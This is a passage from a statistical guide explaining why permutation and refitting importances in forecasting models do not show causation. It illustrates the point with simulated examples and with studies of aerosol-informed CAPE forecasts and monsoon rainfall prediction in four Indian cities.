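None of the conclusions in the table is causal, and a better importance measure would not change that. Suppose that X is standard normal and acts on Y, so that Y = X + standard normal noise. Now suppose instead that Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 2 and acts on X, so that X = Y/2 + noise with variance ½. Both mechanisms give X and Y the same joint distribution, so every forecast, score and importance is the same, including the 0.467 for X. But if someone raises X by one unit, Y rises by one unit under the first mechanism and does not change under the second.

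### Inputs that carry the expected level

The most common misreading is to treat the top-ranked input as a cause. That input is usually an earlier forecast of the same quantity, the mean of an ensemble, or a recent value of the outcome. In the German studies, the ensemble's temperature and gust forecasts ranked first, and in the HIV study, the CD4 count before treatment did. These inputs set the centre of the forecast distribution, and the CRPS penalises errors in the centre more heavily than errors in the width.

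An input can rank first without affecting the outcome at all. For example, changing an ensemble mean stored in a computer would not change tomorrow's temperature. The ensemble mean predicts the temperature because both depend on the state of the atmosphere when the simulation starts. Similarly, a laboratory record of a CD4 count does not affect the patient, though the state of the immune system that it records persists.

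A calendar variable can also rank high without being a cause. In the guide's example of a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals, the number of days since the start of 2011 was among the six most important inputs under both shuffling and refitting. The day count does not itself cause rentals, but presumably stands for the growth of the service.

A strong forecast among the inputs also changes what the other ranks mean. Let Y = A + 0.3D + noise, where A, D and the noise are independent and standard normal. D really acts on Y, which rises by 0.3 for each unit of D. A weather service provides a forecast F that equals A + 0.3D plus an error with standard deviation 0.5. A model that receives F and D then issues the ideal forecast, with mean 0.8F + 0.06D and variance 1.2. The CRPS importances are:

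| Model's inputs | Importance of F | Importance of D |
|---|---|---|
| F and D | 0.383 | 0.002 |
| D only | – | 0.036 |

D has the same effect on Y in both rows, but its importance falls by a factor of 19 because F already contains most of that effect. In a post-processing model, the secondary inputs therefore rank by how much they help to correct the forecast. If a weather service corrected its temperature forecasts for altitude beforehand, station altitude would rank lower in Rasp and Lerch's linear network, even though its effect on temperature would be unchanged.

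### Proxies

A proxy is an input that stands in for something else that matters. For example, humidity at 850 hPa ranked above cloud cover in the German temperature networks, though it probably represents cloud cover. Rasp and Lerch group this humidity with shortwave radiation as an indicator of how much sunshine reaches the ground.

A proxy can rank above a direct forecast of the cause just because it is the more accurate indicator. Suppose cloudiness affects temperature, but the model has only two imperfect indicators of it, a cloud forecast and humidity, each equal to the true cloudiness plus an error. The error has a standard deviation of 1 for the cloud forecast and 0.5 for humidity, while cloudiness and the remaining noise in the temperature both have a standard deviation of 1. The ideal forecast gives humidity four times the weight of the cloud forecast, and the CRPS importance is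 0.262 for humidity and 0.029 for the cloud forecast. This ranking reflects how well the simulation forecasts the two quantities, so the cloud forecast's low importance does not show that clouds hardly affect temperature. Humidity may also be an earlier link in the causal chain, since moist air forms clouds.

### Common causes, worked with numbers

König and colleagues simulate a case in which a variable C influences both an input and the outcome:

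- C and X₁ are independent and standard normal.
- X₂ = C + noise with standard deviation 1.
- X₃ = C + noise with standard deviation 0.5.
- Y = X₁ + X₂ + C + noise with standard deviation 0.5.

The model receives X₁, X₂ and X₃ but not C. König and colleagues drew 100,000 cases, kept a tenth for testing, and fitted a linear regression with weights of 1.0, 1.17 and 0.67. These agree with the ideal forecast, whose variance is 5/12. X₃ gets its weight because it is the best available indicator of C. For the ideal forecast, the CRPS importances are:

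| Input | Rise in Y if someone raises the input by 1 | Ordinary shuffling | Conditional shuffling | Refitting | Shuffling among cases with the same C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| X₂ | 1 | 1.27 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0 |

X₃ has no effect on Y, yet its importance is clearly positive under all three standard measures. Shuffling X₃ more than doubles the mean CRPS from its baseline of 0.364. Conditional shuffling and refitting can't reveal that X₃ has no effect, because they account only for the model's inputs.

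The last column holds C fixed, although C was not an input to the model. König and colleagues call this relative feature importance. In their experiment, which used knockoffs as the replacement values, the importance of X₃ vanished, that of X₂ fell and that of X₁ stayed the same. Analysts can do this only if they have measured C and have a reason to suspect it.

### Consequences of the outcome

Suppose the severity of a disease is Y = X + noise, where X is a risk factor, and a symptom score S equals Y plus an error with standard deviation 0.5. X and the noise are standard normal. The ideal forecast of Y has mean (X + 4S)/5, and the CRPS importance is 0.94 for the symptom and 0.05 for the risk factor. The symptom is about 20 times as important, but a doctor has to lower X to reduce Y, because treating the symptom does not change the disease.

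Even when a forecast is made in advance, an input can be an effect of the outcome, because a process can begin long before anyone records its outcome. A disease that a hospital diagnoses in June may already have caused weight loss in March, and a model trained on the March data will use it.

Consequences can also make an unrelated input look useful. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* gives an example with five inputs, in which a linear model explained 94% of the variance:

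ŷ = 0.329x₁ + 0.323x₂ − 0.327x₃ + 0.342x₄ + 0.334x₅

All five weights are about the same size, although x₃, x₄ and x₅ do not cause Y. One gets these weights if x₁ and x₂ cause Y, Y causes x₄ and x₅, and x₃ is a separate cause of x₅. In that case x₃ is unrelated to Y, but it helps the model interpret x₅, because a high x₅ is weaker evidence of a high Y when x₃ is also high. Even conditional shuffling would give x₃ a positive importance.

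### Real causes with no importance

A true cause can have an importance of zero. In another simulation by König and colleagues, X₁ acts on X₂, which acts on X₃, which acts on Y. X₁ also acts on Y through X₄. All the coefficients are 1, so raising X₁ by one unit raises Y by two. The fitted regression, however, was

forecast = 0.00x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 1.01x₃ + 1.00x₄

Once X₃ and X₄ are in the model, X₁ and X₂ add nothing, and their importance is zero under ordinary shuffling, conditional shuffling and refitting. For the ideal forecast, the CRPS importances of X₃ and X₄ are 1.16 and 1.13. Someone who used only the ranking to decide how to change Y would overlook X₁, which has the largest effect of the four.

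An importance measure can miss a cause when another input provides similar information, even if neither input affects the other. Bénard and colleagues note that if two inputs are highly correlated with each other and with the outcome, an analyst can drop one without losing accuracy, but an expert in the field may need to know about both. Their refitting method aims to find a small set of inputs that forecasts well, and they recommend other methods, such as Shapley effects, for finding every influential input.

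### Aerosols and storm energy

*Improving Ensemble CAPE Forecasts with a Diffusion Model Incorporating Aerosol Information* (James, Guinness and DeGaetano, 2026) describes a real application where several of these difficulties occur together. Convective available potential energy (CAPE) is the energy available to rising air, measured in joules per kilogram. High values favour severe storms. A diffusion model generates a forecast by gradually removing noise from a random field. The model in this paper produces 30 forecast fields of CAPE over the United States, six hours ahead, for April to September.

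The model receives the six-hour CAPE forecast and the estimate of current CAPE from the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main American weather model. It also receives the aerosol optical depth, a measure of how strongly particles in the air block light, for black carbon, organic carbon, sulfates, sea salt and dust. GFS has no aerosol inputs. Aerosols can raise CAPE by warming the air above the lowest layer, or reduce it by shading the ground.

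Black carbon and organic carbon had a correlation of 0.90, so James and colleagues shuffled them together with the same permutation. They shuffled sulfates separately, since their correlations with the two carbons were only 0.36 and 0.29. The test data covered 549 days from 2023 to 2025, and the score was the CRPS:

| Input | Rise in mean CRPS (J/kg) |
|---|---|
| GFS six-hour CAPE forecast | 215.7 ± 0.8 |
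| GFS estimate of current CAPE | 67.6 ± 1.6 |
| Black and organic carbon | 0.186 ± 0.05 |
| Sulfates | 0.053 ± 0.009 |
| Sea salt | 0.028 ± 0.006 |
| Dust | −0.003 ± 0.003 |

James and colleagues expected the GFS forecast to rank first, because the model's task is in effect to correct it. It is the clearest kind of location input because it forecasts the same quantity for the same hour. Its importance is more than a thousand times that of the carbon aerosols, but the forecast has no effect on the atmosphere.

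The aerosol ranks show that this model relies a little on carbon and sulfates when it corrects GFS, but not that carbon changes CAPE. Forest fire smoke contains carbon, and the hot, dry weather that helps fires spread may also affect CAPE directly, which would make the weather a common cause of both. James and colleagues suggest that carbon helps the model adjust its forecasts in particular regions, so it may also use carbon as a marker of location. They shuffled the two types of carbon together, even though the two interact with sunlight differently, so the result doesn't show which one the model uses.

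The value for dust does not show that dust has no effect. James and colleagues point out that there is less dust over North America than over Africa or Asia, and that within the United States it is most common near the Pacific coast, where the air is rarely unstable. The ± values measure only the variation between five shuffles, so they also understate the uncertainty about the small positive values.

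As further evidence for aerosols, the study compares two diffusion models. The one without aerosols had a CRPS 20.4% lower than that of the American ensemble system, GEFS, and the one with them had a CRPS 24.9% lower. This gain is hard to reconcile with the table, where the aerosol importances add up to about 0.26 J/kg. For that total to equal 4.5% of GEFS's score, the score would have to be about 6 J/kg, which is implausibly small for a quantity whose forecasts worsen by 216 J/kg after one shuffle. Shuffling all the aerosols together might give a somewhat larger total, but the aerosol values probably explain little of the gain.

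A second year of fine-tuning data alone raised the aerosol model's advantage over GEFS from 14.1% to 24.9%, so a gap of 4.5 points between two trained models could easily come from something other than their inputs, such as differences in training. For the most extreme CAPE values, the versions with and without aerosols did not differ significantly. James and colleagues state that better forecasts do not prove a causal link between aerosols and CAPE, and they propose a formal causal analysis as future work.

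### Near-zero importances in Delhi

Ghosh, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for Short-Term Precipitation Prediction in Four Major Indian Cities*, trained a separate neural network for each of Bengaluru, Mumbai, Delhi and Kolkata. The networks forecast the next day's average monsoon rainfall as a single number, so the importances are rises in root mean square error, not in the CRPS:

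| City | Error before shuffling (mm/day) | Most important inputs | Largest rise in error (mm/day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru | 0.21 | Wind speed and direction | about 0.006 |
| Mumbai | 0.52 | Convective rain, cloud cover | about 0.008 |
| Kolkata | 1.80 | Evaporation, surface temperature | about 0.006 |
| Delhi | 0.48 | None stands out | close to zero |

In Delhi most values lay between −0.008 and 0, so shuffling left the forecasts as good as before or slightly better. Ghosh and colleagues think that several inputs can replace one another and that sampling variability accounts for the negative values. They do not conclude that the inputs are physically irrelevant.

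The network's design supports this interpretation. Its inputs include each variable's values from the previous three days, and it processes seven days in sequence. It therefore receives the same information several times, and shuffling one column leaves the other copies intact.

Another of their experiments suggests a different explanation. They reduced each input slightly and measured how much the forecast changed. In Delhi, reducing the convective rain rate from two days earlier changed the forecast by almost 0.45 mm, more than any input did in the other cities. A network that responds this strongly to an input but loses no accuracy when the input is shuffled may have learned a response that does not help on new data. Shuffling all versions of one variable together would help decide between the explanations, because a group that carries real information should then have clearly positive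 importance.

The other cities' rankings also rest on small increases in error. Shuffling Kolkata's top input raised the error by only about 0.3%. Ghosh and colleagues describe their experiment with reduced inputs as a causal sensitivity analysis, but it changes the network's inputs, not the weather. They explicitly make no claim of causation in their conclusion.

### What rankings can do for science

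Some scientific questions need no causal answer. The guide describes a doctor who wants to know whether a biomarker improves the prediction of a disease, or whether cheaper measurements could replace it. Importance measures can answer both questions, under the premises in the table. Ghosh and colleagues use their rankings to suggest which weather variables need the most careful quality control in each city. That choice depends only on which variables the network relies on.

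Researchers can also use a ranking to generate hypotheses. A model trained on thousands of days may use a relationship that nobody thought to look for, and an unexpectedly high rank can help researchers find it. The result for carbon aerosols is a reasonable starting point for a physical study. A low rank is a poor reason to drop a hypothesis, because a cause can rank low when a substitute or an earlier forecast carries the same information.

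Comparing rankings with known physics can also help reveal errors in the data. The high rank of altitude in the linear temperature network has a simple physical explanation. If altitude had ranked last, or soil moisture from the wrong month had ranked first, a forecaster would have suspected an error.

Such checks are weak when almost any ranking would pass. Ghosh and colleagues find all four cities' patterns consistent with earlier research. They match even Delhi's flat pattern to the view that rain there depends on many regional factors, but they might have found support for a peaked one just as easily. The guide also cites a study in which practitioners mostly chose explanation methods for superficial reasons, such as whether the output agreed with their intuition. A check is more convincing if the researcher writes down the expected ranking before computing the actual one.

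### What a causal claim needs

A causal claim needs information beyond the joint distribution of the inputs and the outcome, such as an assumed causal graph or data from an intervention or natural experiment. *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the lack of a causal interpretation limits the use of importance measures in clinical work and public health, and relates these measures to treatment effects.

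A causal graph is a diagram that shows which variables act on which. The researcher has to justify it from knowledge of the subject, and uses it mainly to decide what to hold fixed. In König and colleagues' example, the graph shows that C acts on both X₃ and Y, so the analyst should measure C and include it as an input. The ideal forecast then has mean X₁ + X₂ + C, with no weight on X₃, and the weights on X₁ and X₂ equal their real effects.

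Holding more variables fixed can make an input look like a cause when it isn't. If X and Y are independent and both act on Z, then Z is a collider, and *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* warns that conditioning on a collider creates an association that is not causal. Suppose X and Y are standard normal and Z = X + Y + standard normal noise. A model that forecasts Y from X and Z has the ideal mean (Z − X)/2, and X has a CRPS importance of 0.18 under ordinary shuffling and 0.12 under conditional shuffling. Without Z in the model, both importances would be zero. The data alone don't show whether a variable is a common cause, which the analyst should hold fixed, or a collider, which the analyst should leave out.

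With a suitable causal graph and a good model, the analyst can estimate an effect instead of relying on an importance. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* explains that the average prediction with an input set to a chosen value can equal the average causal effect if the remaining inputs are the right ones to adjust for. For a distributional model, averaging the forecast distributions in the same way gives the distribution of the outcome under that setting. These estimates also show the direction and size of the effect, which a permutation importance doesn't.

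An intervention makes much of this reasoning unnecessary. Assigning a treatment at random breaks its links with every common cause, measured or not. Researchers can't randomly assign aerosols to the atmosphere, but they can run a physical weather model twice from the same starting conditions, with and without aerosols, and compare the CAPE. The result is only as reliable as the model's physics.

A natural experiment uses a change that came from outside the system. If a new rule suddenly cut sulfur emissions in one region but not in a neighbouring one, comparing how CAPE then changed in the two regions would give an estimate of the effect of sulfates. This assumes that CAPE would otherwise have changed in the same way in both regions, which no importance ranking can test.
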